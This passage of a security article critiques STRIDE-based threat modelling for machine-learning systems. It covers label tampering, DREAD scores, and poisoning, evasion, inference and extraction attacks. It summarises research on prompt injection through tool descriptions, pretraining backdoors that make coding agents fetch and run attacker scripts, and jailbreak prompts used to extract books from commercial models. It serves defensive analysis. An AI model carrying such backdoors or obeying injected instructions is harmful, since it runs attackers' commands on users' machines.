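In the spoofing tree, an attacker poses as Lightsource to TOREADOR, or as TOREADOR's model to Lightsource. TOREADOR supports two-factor authentication, but if Lightsource's staff have only usernames and passwords, an attacker could crack a password or steal one with a phishing email. Nothing in this tree is specific to machine learning, and Mauri and Damiani call this a standard failure of distributed platforms.

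The tampering tree has one branch for injecting false data and another for changing the labels on genuine data. The data logger's signature lets the analyst delete the injection branch, because an attacker cannot produce readings with a valid signature. Slides for a course on STRIDE-AI call this "tree pruning", in which each security control removes the branches it blocks. But the signature does not stop label flipping, because Lightsource adds the labels after the logger has signed the readings. An attacker could change "faulty" to "normal" and every signature would still be valid. A second signature covering each reading together with its label would protect the data on its way to TOREADOR, but not if an attacker changed the labels before Lightsource signed them.

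This is the most useful result in the case study. The tree shows which part of the signed data the signature leaves exposed, which a team could easily miss by assuming that signed data is safe. But the result comes from following the data step by step. The asset table contributed only the category "tampering", which Microsoft's element-by-element method would also have produced, because tampering applies to every data flow. That method would also have prompted the analyst to consider information disclosure and denial of service, and to look for spoofing at the two platforms rather than in the stream between them.

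The rest of the case study also omits information disclosure. The 2021 paper lists nine assets in the solar-farm system but doesn't list confidentiality as a property of any of them. Yet the course slides give two examples of theft, eavesdropping on the connection from the sensors and stealing a key from a sensor, and recommend encrypting the connection to guard against eavesdropping. Mauri and Damiani let the expert choose which properties matter for each asset, so an analyst could add confidentiality, but nothing in the case study would prompt them to do so.

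### The slowed model

The 2022 paper adds the trained model, which needs integrity and availability and so faces tampering and denial of service. Mauri and Damiani draw a tree only for tampering. In their example, someone with remote access to the platform switches the model from a graphics processor to an ordinary one, which doubles its response time, so its predictions are out of date when they arrive.

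They call this an energy-latency attack. The attacker has access to the platform and changes how the model runs, rather than sending it inputs designed to slow it down. Changing a setting without permission can reasonably be called tampering, but the harm is delay, which would normally count as denial of service. The choice of category affects the defense. A team worried about tampering might check that nobody had altered the model file, and that check would pass even though predictions arrived late. Monitoring response times would reveal the problem.

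### DREAD scores

Mauri and Damiani use DREAD, another Microsoft method, to decide which threats to deal with first. Each threat gets a rating from 1 to 10 for damage potential, reproducibility (whether the attack works every time), exploitability (how easily someone could carry it out), affected users and discoverability, and its score is the average of the five ratings.

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
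|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data stream: spoofing | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Training data stream: tampering | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Trained model: tampering | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |

All three count as medium risk. The totals behind the 4.0 and 4.4 scores differ by only two points, so rating the damage from spoofing at 7 instead of 5 would have produced a tie. A 7 is plausible because the damage could include a backdoor in the model or false power production figures.

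DREAD's weaknesses were familiar by then. According to *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), a textbook chapter from the University of Wisconsin, it began with Jason Taylor of the Internet Explorer team and appeared in a 2003 book by Howard and LeBlanc. *The DREAD Pirates*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, calls it a poor way to rank problems and says it survived because of its name. According to the course slides, Microsoft abandoned it. Mauri and Damiani accept that subjective ratings make its results inconsistent, and they use it only for a quick preliminary assessment.

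As evidence of that inconsistency, they cite Shoufan and Damiani (2017), *On inter-Rater reliability of information security experts*. The study asked 20 security experts to rate confidentiality, integrity and availability in 45 scenarios involving data sent between drones and the ground; it did not test DREAD. Agreement, corrected for chance, was between 13.8% and 20.1%. Fourteen of the experts tended to favor a particular rating, and adding more than ten experts did not make the results more reliable. Agreement was higher for scenarios that most of the experts thought needed tight security.

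These results are more relevant to the earlier STRIDE-AI step, where an expert decides which properties an asset needs. If experts disagree about three properties for a drone's radio link, they may well disagree about six for a training set. A fixed table should reduce the disagreement if its entries are right.

### Gaps in the tables

Several entries do not fit the attacks listed beside them. The row for raw data does not list integrity as a property, so it omits tampering as a threat, although the same row includes an attacker who stealthily modifies the data. The omission is partly explained by the row's other attack, in which a company publishes its own data in a biased form. The company is not an unauthorized third party, so it does not violate integrity as Mauri and Damiani define it. That explanation does not apply to an outsider who alters the data, and in the solar-farm case Mauri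 and Damiani do list integrity as a property of raw data.

The attack is input perturbation, which seems out of place under raw data in any case. Mauri and Damiani define raw data as information gathered at the start of the life cycle, before anyone transforms it, whereas a perturbation changes what a user submits to a finished model. Their general list has no asset for such live inputs, so they had to add one, "input data", for the solar farm.

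Labeled data has the opposite problem. One listed attack adds so many random samples that no model trained on the data can produce anything meaningful. Mauri and Damiani say that this attack targets availability, but they do not include availability among the properties that labeled data needs. The table lists availability for validation data and augmented data, so it would be inconsistent to omit it for labeled data on the grounds that the attack affects the trained model's availability, which is already required, rather than the data's.

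Mauri and Damiani apply their swap test to training, validation and augmented data but leave confidentiality out of all three rows, where a reader would most expect it. The row for inferences also omits confidentiality, although the only attack it lists is eavesdropping. They do include confidentiality for the deployed model, so an analyst who worked through every asset would still come to membership inference and model inversion, but might not think of someone copying the labeled dataset from a server.

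Dividing a system into assets can also hide threats. A trained model's file contains its parameters, but the table lists confidentiality as a requirement only for the parameters and integrity only for the trained model. An analyst who listed only one of these assets would miss either theft or alteration of the file.

The row for deployed models includes all six properties, which avoids omissions but does little to narrow the search. It lists inversion, evasion and membership inference together without matching each attack to the property it violates, so the table doesn't show which STRIDE category each belongs in. Bad requirements count as denial of service because they can produce a useless model, but the usual defenses against denial of service, such as limiting requests, would not help.

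A team could correct most of these entries and keep the method. Mauri and Damiani expected the lists of failures to need constant updating, and they thought it infeasible to list every failure at the first attempt. Their case study hardly tests the FMEA, which is a more serious limitation. The expert identifies the stream as labeled data and looks up its properties in a completed table. A new kind of asset would require the full analysis, and the paper gives no worked example of deriving a property from a failure mode.

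STRIDE-AI also does not specify defenses. Mauri and Damiani hoped that a method based on properties would guide the choice of security controls, but they acknowledged in 2022 that no set of controls designed for machine learning was available. They suggested distributed ledgers, which are shared records that are hard to alter, as a possible basis for such a set.

### How much control does the attacker have?

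Later researchers still focus on assets but do not always use STRIDE. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that automates part of the work. In *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, Karagjaur (2025) drew 24 variants of attack on language-model systems from 45 sources. Three Intel employees, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), make the fullest argument for the asset-based approach in *Threat Modeling for AI*.

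Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object to starting from attacks, as analysts do with ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems published by the US organization MITRE. For each attack, an analyst has to check whether every step would work against the product, and has to examine the product again when a new attack appears. The analyst also needs to know how suppliers built the datasets and models the product relies on, and few teams have that information. They propose examining the product once, recording what an attacker could do to each asset, and comparing that record with a reusable list of what each attack requires. They have written software to make the comparison.

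Their eight asset types are inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters, the criteria for validating or monitoring a model, and the results of that validation or monitoring. Inputs include prompts, retrieved documents and tool descriptions, which STRIDE-AI's general table leaves out. Instead of a single threat for each property, they distinguish nine capabilities.

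| Property | Capability | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Inspect | Read the whole asset |
| Confidentiality | Partially inspect | Read some of it |
| Confidentiality | Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from how the system behaves |
| Confidentiality | Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it |
| Integrity | Make arbitrary changes | Alter any part of it |
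| Integrity | Make limited changes | Alter some of it, or alter it only within constraints |
| Integrity | Influence | Affect it indirectly, usually through a related asset |
| Integrity | Contribute | Add to it without being able to read it |
| Availability | Withhold | Prevent access to it |

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider the "Contribute" capability especially common and damaging in AI. For example, someone who writes a tool's description may fully control that text, which the system then adds to a user's prompt. The attacker cannot read the user's request, but adding instructions to the prompt is enough for prompt injection. Control over part of an asset generally gives weaker control over the whole, and control over one asset gives weaker control over others that depend on it. An attacker who can rewrite a training set can thus influence the model.

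The main example is a backdoor in a filter that blocks offensive advertisements. The attacker must add harmless advertisements containing a trigger pattern to the training data, and later put the same pattern on an offensive one. If the attacker cannot afford to buy advertising space, the backdoor is useless. Someone who had broken into the victim's storage could also plant the trigger, but the analysis records the weakest capability that would suffice. A team that looked only for break-ins would miss an attacker who submits data to be collected.

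For the solar farm, these distinctions describe the result more clearly than "tampering" does. The data logger's signature prevents an attacker from adding false readings, but the attacker can still make limited changes to the data by altering its labels.

The approach also connects assets that STRIDE-AI's tables treat separately. In another example, a coding agent can edit a project's list of software packages and run the command that installs them. An attacker publishes a malicious package under the same name as one of the company's internal packages, then prompts the agent to add that name without specifying a source. The installer downloads the public version. The agent has permission for each action, so examining the project file and the installer separately might not reveal the attack.

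The method of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also has gaps. It covers only confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a team would need another method for spoofing, repudiation and elevation of privilege. When they analyze a system that answers questions from company documents, they describe jailbreaking as a capability to "execute", which is not among their nine capabilities. They list the ability to get past the prompt filter as a requirement for a jailbreak, but whether an attacker has that ability is much of what an analyst would want to find out. They illustrate the method with examples but do not measure whether teams that use it find more threats. The software can match a product only to attacks that someone has entered in its list.

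For assets from outside suppliers, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues let a team justify trust by recording where a model came from, who made it and how widely others have studied it. That saves work, but a reputable source can still deliver false data, as in Microsoft's oil-futures example. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also require a written reason for each assumption, so a team that learns of a break-in at a supplier can at least find and revise the assumptions that depended on that supplier.

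## Are poisoning and evasion forms of tampering?

Poisoning corrupts a model's training data, and evasion alters the input to a trained model. Both lead to wrong outputs, so researchers usually class them as attacks on integrity, the property that tampering violates. But tampering normally means modifying someone else's data or code, and an attacker can often poison or evade a model by changing only things they own or are allowed to edit. An analyst who classifies such an attack as tampering may choose signatures and access controls that don't stop it.

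In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) draw on Uber's and Google's machine learning platforms to classify attacks by three goals: tampering, denial of service and information disclosure. Evasion counts as tampering because it makes the model wrong about a particular input. Poisoning counts as tampering if the attacker wants particular inputs misclassified, and as denial of service if the attacker wants so many errors that the model becomes useless. This is a sensible way to classify goals, but it covers little of how attackers get poisoned data into the training set. Bitton and colleagues assume that a poisoner can write to the training dataset, but later research has shown that attackers often don't need that access.

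### How poisoning works

The simplest poisoning method is label flipping, in which the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels. According to Vassilev and colleagues, ruining a whole model this way may take a large share of the data, but several mislabeled examples can be enough to change the model's answer on one chosen target.

An attacker can also add new examples without changing existing ones. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, researchers wrote "spam" emails containing long runs of words common in legitimate mail. A filter trained on these emails learned to associate those words with spam and began to block genuine messages. "Clean-label" attacks work even when the attacker cannot choose the labels, as when a company collects suspicious files from the public and labels them with antivirus software. These attacks alter examples so that they mislead the model even when correctly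 labeled.

An attacker plants a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and changing their labels to a chosen class. The model learns to associate the trigger with that class. The attacker usually has to act twice, first on the training data and later on an input.

Vassilev and colleagues describe real cases. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to poison its spam filter. Others submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to a virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family of ransomware. Both groups used channels open to the public.

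### Poisoning without write access

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an outsider could be sure of getting poisoned data into a dataset. Their first attack is to buy expired domains that a published dataset lists. They looked for these in datasets such as LAION-400M, which gives web addresses and captions for about 400 million images. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60.

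Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the missing images, without serving any. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To estimate the effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, without changing any captions, and trained a model on it. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had already poisoned real datasets this way and found none.

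The second attack targets Wikipedia. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but many developers train models on official snapshots, which Wikipedia produces on a published schedule and in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied gets the false text into the snapshot, where it stays after volunteers correct the live article.

Attackers can also poison training data through comment sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment on a random web page would end up in a language model's training data. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. When they replaced these with their own text in saved copies of the pages, 71.9% of the replacements survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the quality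 filters. The overall chance is the product of these figures, about 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. The estimate relies on one openly published set of filters, and large AI companies may use stricter ones. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements because crawlers do not save their text.

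### How much poison it takes

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

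Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The attack was meant to make the models write gibberish whenever their input contained the trigger. It failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

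The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones the attack needed.

Souly and colleagues planted backdoors during pretraining that made models write gibberish, which is a nuisance. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

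Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests containing the trigger.

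The trigger in that test was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths might occur naturally on the target company's machines, so the attacker could skip the usual second step of planting the trigger after training. A rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant, worked as a trigger on only 10.5% of requests.

Poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a note about a software fix, worked far better than sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. The conversations achieved only 3.2% with the file-path trigger.

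These results do not show that 250 documents could take over an agent. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. When they used 2,500 documents with the rare string as the trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of requests, though they tested this on only one model. That might be enough for an attacker with many targets, but more complex behavior seems to require more poisoned documents.

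The evidence on how model size affects poisoning is mixed. Hu and colleagues' attack grew stronger as models got larger. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favor one company over another, and found that larger models kept less of the bias after fine-tuning. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference for the attacker's company by 19 percentage points before fine-tuning but by only 2.6 afterward. The form of the poison may explain part of the difference between the two studies, because Graf and colleagues used questions and answers, which resemble the sample conversations that worked badly for Hu and colleagues.

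### Which category fits poisoning?

Whether poisoning is tampering depends on how the poisoned data gets in. An intruder who changes records or labels in a company's database is tampering with stored data. Access controls help keep the intruder out. A hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) or a digital signature will reveal the change if it covers the part the attacker alters. In Mauri and Damiani's solar-farm case, this protection did not cover the labels.

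Buying an expired domain is closer to spoofing. The new owner changes nothing on the victim's systems and relies on people who still trust the address because of its former owner. The usual defense against spoofing, checking that the site is genuine, would fail because the attacker owns the domain. Carlini and colleagues easily obtained valid security certificates for the domains they bought. They recommend a defense against tampering, which is to publish a hash of every image so that downloaders can reject any file that has changed since the dataset's creators saw it.

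Hashes have a serious drawback in this setting because they also reject harmless changes, and sites routinely resize and re-encode their images. Carlini and colleagues found nothing malicious in the domains they sampled, and nobody was known to have tried the attack. About 175 million of LAION-400M's images had changed by April 2022, so a strict check would have discarded more than two-fifths of the dataset.

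Someone who posts a comment or publishes a web page under their own name fits neither category well. The site allows comments, so the attacker has not broken any access rule, and is not impersonating anybody. Under Mauri and Damiani's definition, integrity requires that unauthorized third parties not add information that a model uses, and one could argue that permission to comment does not cover adding to a model's training data. On that reading the attack is tampering, but signatures and hashes would not stop it, because they would only protect the poisoned comment from later changes. The same is true of a false edit in an official Wikipedia snapshot.

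Checks on provenance (where each piece of data came from and who could have changed it) are more relevant. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages on which anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest taking articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have time to reverse the bad ones.

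If the attacker wants to ruin the model's accuracy in general, the harm is denial of service, as Bitton and colleagues classify it. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of their training data grew. The damage followed a power law in the share, so doing the same general damage with a bigger dataset would probably take more poison, whereas a backdoor may need only a fixed number of documents. General damage is also easier to notice, because it lowers the accuracy figures that developers already monitor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models showed no such drop, averaging 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, against 58.3% for a clean one.

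| How the attacker poisons the model | Closest category | Defense the category suggests | Where that defense fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters stored data or labels | Tampering | Access control, hashes, signatures | The data was false before anyone signed it |
| Takes over a trusted web address | Spoofing | Checking that the site is genuine | The attacker owns the address; a hash of the content works better |
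| Posts text on a site that accepts it | Tampering, loosely | Hashes, signatures | Nobody altered the text after the attacker posted it; provenance checks are more useful |
| Adds enough bad data to ruin accuracy | Denial of service | Monitoring accuracy, restoring an older model | A backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged |

A backdoor's effect can belong to a different STRIDE category from the method used to plant it. Souly and colleagues call their gibberish attack a denial-of-service backdoor, and Hu and colleagues' version lets a stranger run programs on the user's computer, which is elevation of privilege. An analyst would do better to record both method and effect, because knowing the method helps protect the data and knowing the effect helps limit the damage if that protection fails. Hu and colleagues recommend giving an agent as few permissions as possible and requiring a person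 to confirm risky commands, measures that work even if nobody finds the poison.

None of STRIDE's categories leads naturally to defenses that change how the model learns. One such defense tests each training example and drops it if it lowers accuracy. Another splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote, so that a few poisoned examples can affect only a few votes. Vassilev and colleagues report that most defenses against backdoors were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers, and that filtering works less well when the poison is a small fraction of the data. Filters would have particular trouble with Hu and colleagues' documents, which read like ordinary technical writing.

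### Tampered model files

Altering a finished model is tampering in the plainest sense. In one attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker takes a trained network, derives a trigger from it, and retrains it so that the trigger produces a chosen output. If the attacker then swaps this version for the original on a company's server, a signature on the original file will reveal the switch.

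However, a signature only shows that the file is the one the supplier signed. If the supplier trained on poisoned data, or is the attacker, the signature will still be valid. An attacker may also interfere with training while leaving the data intact. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. The attacker manipulates the random choices to make the model less accurate on chosen classes. Checking the data or the signature on the finished file would not reveal this, so a team would have to examine the training code.

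Buyers can try to inspect the model itself. Some tools search for a pattern that reliably changes a model's answers. Others train a second model to recognize models with backdoors, which can require thousands of examples. Vassilev and colleagues call resisting this kind of supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem.

### How evasion works

A linear classifier shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

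*score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ*

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and a file is classified as malicious if its score is above zero. The attacker lowers each input by 0.01 where the weight is positive and raises it by 0.01 where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0. A malicious file with a score of 0.6 now scores −0.4 and is classified as harmless.

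Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.03. This is why a model can handle noise well and still fail against an attacker. The attacker's effect grows with the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and the same weights, the same change of 0.01 to each input would move the score by 10.

Neural networks may behave almost linearly for small changes to an input, although they are not linear overall. The attacker calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which each input affects the model's error, and uses it in place of the weights. Halder and colleagues list this "local linearity" as one of several proposed explanations for adversarial examples. Another is that models rely on patterns that help predict the answer but that people do not notice.

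The attacker does not need a copy of the model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods can find a working change to the input by querying the model, typically fewer than 1,000 times. An attacker can also craft the input on a different model and use it on the target, because adversarial examples often transfer between models.

### How well models resist evasion

Adversarial training is the best-known defense against evasion. Developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model the correct answers to them. This helps, but it requires a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Robust training methods for poisoning have a similar name but work differently, by limiting the influence of bad training examples.

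Researchers often measure progress on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. The robust models compared in *VanillaBench* (2026) correctly classify between 27% and 64% of pictures under attack and between 82% and 94% of unaltered pictures, compared with over 99% of unaltered pictures for an ordinary model. The best of the ten models examined in *Auto-ART* (2026) reaches 70.69% under attack, so even on this small and heavily studied problem it gets about three pictures in ten wrong.

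Large commercial models are vulnerable as well. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind* (2026) gives examples of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which all have newer successors, describing an altered picture of a pizza as a scene with elephants. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tested a transferable attack on 24 models that accept images, including ten leading commercial ones. The attack succeeded more often than earlier methods. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers crafted images on publicly available models and used them against commercial ones. Claude Opus 4.6 described a picture of a woman and its altered copy as two different people, even when the images were side by side.

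Criminals may not need such methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 adversarial pages, whose creators had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

### Which category fits evasion?

The argument for classing evasion as tampering is that it makes the model's output wrong, which is why Bitton and colleagues and Vassilev and colleagues treat it as an attack on integrity. The label fits well when the attacker changes something that belongs to somebody else, such as by putting stickers on a road sign. It fits badly when a malware author edits his own program or a user uploads her own altered photograph, because both are submitting their own files to a system designed to accept them.

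Signing does not help in either case. If a camera signed every picture it took, its picture of the road sign with stickers on it would still be authentic. Provenance checks have a similar weakness, because the model can misclassify a file even if it came from a registered customer. They may still help investigators trace an attack afterwards.

Spoofing is a better description when the model identifies people. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers printed eyeglass frames with a pattern that misled face recognition. The wearer could either avoid recognition or pass for another person. Passing for another person is spoofing, and classifying it that way helps identify useful defenses, such as also requiring a password or having an employee check the person's identity.

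Those defenses also work against cruder disguises. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. An analyst who considered only mathematical perturbations might have missed most of them. But someone who wears the glasses to avoid a watchlist is not claiming to be anyone in particular, and a misread stop sign has nothing to do with identity.

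Marshall and colleagues at Microsoft compare the most serious perturbations to elevation of privilege, but concede that they are not necessarily examples of it. They justify the comparison by saying that the attacker now controls the model. This is an exaggeration, because the attacker has obtained one wrong answer and the model will treat everyone else's inputs as before.

Whether an attacker who fools a model gains any privilege depends on what the system does with the model's answer. If a malware filter is a company's only defense against malicious uploads, fooling it lets the attacker run a program that the company meant to block. An attacker gains no privilege when a photo app mistakes a cat for a dog. Considering elevation of privilege is therefore useful mainly because it draws attention to what a system allows based on a model's answer.

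It seems best to categorize an attack by its consequence. It is spoofing if the wrong answer lets someone pass as another person, elevation of privilege if it permits a forbidden action, and tampering if it only corrupts a result that people or other programs rely on. Robust training should be listed as a defense in all three cases, although an engineer who learned STRIDE on ordinary software would not think of it from any of these categories. It should not be the only defense, because an attacker who can try many files needs just one that works. A company that uses a malware filter should therefore also restrict what a file can do after it passes the filter.

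## Are model inversion, membership inference and model extraction all information disclosure?

Model inversion, membership inference and model extraction all give an attacker private information, so information disclosure is the obvious STRIDE category for them. But the attacker sends only queries that the service allows and infers the information from the answers, without reading any stored file. Defenses designed for ordinary leaks are therefore less effective than an analyst might expect.

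Copying a model's weights from a badly configured storage account is ordinary information disclosure. The intruder gets an exact copy, whatever the model's size, and can run it without sending the owner any queries. Access control and encryption are the right defenses, as they would be for a customer list.

### Working backward to the training data

In model inversion, the attacker starts with a label and searches for an input that matches it. Suppose a face recognition service returns a name and a confidence score for each picture. The attacker submits a picture, changes it slightly, keeps the change if the score for "Alice" rises, and repeats. The result is the picture that the model most strongly associates with Alice. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment that reconstructed faces from a name and access to the model. People hired online could use a reconstructed picture to pick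 the right person from a line-up with 95% accuracy.

Model inversion reconstructs a typical example of a class, so it reveals the most when the class is a single person. Reconstructing the class "cat" would reveal nobody's private information. Inversion can also recover one missing fact about a person. In the 2015 study, researchers used a decision tree trained on 332 people's answers to a survey about steak to infer whether each of them had admitted to cheating on a partner.

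Membership inference works because training reduces a model's errors on the examples it sees. The simplest version, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as one of the most efficient, measures the model's loss (how wrong its answer is) on a record. If the loss is lower than the average for training examples, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data. This conclusion can be wrong if the record is easy to predict, because the model may have a low loss on it without having trained on it. A stronger attack, LiRA, trains reference models with and without the record, then tests which group the target model's output resembles more.

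Training reference models takes a lot of compute, so researchers had mostly tried weaker attacks on large language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) applied LiRA to models with up to a billion parameters. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random training record above a random unseen one, so guessing would score 0.5. An attacker would often be wrong about a typical document, although this average can hide a few unusual records that the attacker identifies with confidence.

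### Text that language models repeat

Language models can also disclose training data by reproducing it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models from 2025 the opening words of a book and told them to continue exactly as in the original. If a model reproduced enough of the text, they kept asking it to continue. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word. These are their results from single runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

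| Model | Jailbreak attempts needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Each jailbreak attempt used the same instruction with random changes, such as swapped letters and odd capitals. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

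Fine-tuning can also expose memorized text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three commercial models on one author's work, and the models then reproduced passages by unrelated authors. About 61% of the recovered passages appeared in neither of two large collections of web text, but 80 of the 81 test books were in Books3 or LibGen, which hold whole books. The researchers took this as strong circumstantial evidence that the developers had trained on complete copies of the books.

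Reciting a passage does not by itself prove that a model memorized it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which a carefully chosen prompt got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same method produced a remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training.

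They therefore compare each passage with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. If there are *N* unseen passages, and *k* of them are at least as probable as the candidate according to the model, the candidate's p-value is:

*p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)*

If a candidate passage ranks above all 99 unseen passages, its p-value is 1/100. An unseen passage would rank that high at most 1% of the time, so the model has probably memorized the candidate. The model OLMo 2 32B completed ten-token endings from unseen Wikipedia articles about 24% as often as endings from Wikipedia articles in its training data. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore due to the text being predictable.

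The same test can reveal membership even when the text cannot be extracted. For some books, Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token passage could count as memorized by Llama 3.1 70B even if its probability was close to 10⁻²⁷. Nobody could sample the model often enough to see such a passage, but an attacker could still infer from its probability that the book was in the training data. The attacker would need detailed probabilities, and commercial services typically return no more than 20 for each token, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026).

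What an attack discloses therefore depends on the data as well as the technique. A published novel is not confidential, so a model that recites it may infringe copyright without revealing a secret, except perhaps that the developer trained on it. Reciting a patient's medical notes is information disclosure in the ordinary sense.

### Copying a small model exactly

Model extraction is easiest to follow with a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. With two features, *x₁* and *x₂*, it computes:

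*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))*

Suppose the secret weights are *w₁* = 2 and *w₂* = −1, and the bias *b* is 0.5. Taking the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) gives the weighted sum. An attacker who knows the type of model needs three queries to recover the weights and bias.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | What it equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | *b* |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | *w₁ + b* |
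| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | *w₂ + b* |

Subtracting the first result from the other two gives *w₁* = 2 and *w₂* = −1. A model with 100 features would need 101 queries.

Marshall and colleagues recommend rounding confidence scores, because most legitimate callers do not need several decimal places. Rounding to two decimals changes the answers to 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and the attacker uses these to calculate weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49. The copy makes nearly the same decisions. When *x₂* is zero, the original switches from "no" to "yes" at *x₁* = −0.250 and the copy at −0.251.

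Hiding the scores altogether would not stop an attacker from copying this model's decisions either. The attacker can search for the points where the answer changes, halving the search interval with each query. When *x₂* is zero, the answer changes at *x₁* = −0.25, and when *x₁* is zero, it changes at *x₂* = 0.5. These two points determine the line between "yes" and "no", which is enough to copy every decision, though not the probabilities. Labels alone can be enough for other models too, but the attack takes more queries, as *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes.

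Real services have been nearly as easy to copy. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who recovered a credit-risk model from the company BigML with 1,150 queries in under 10 minutes.

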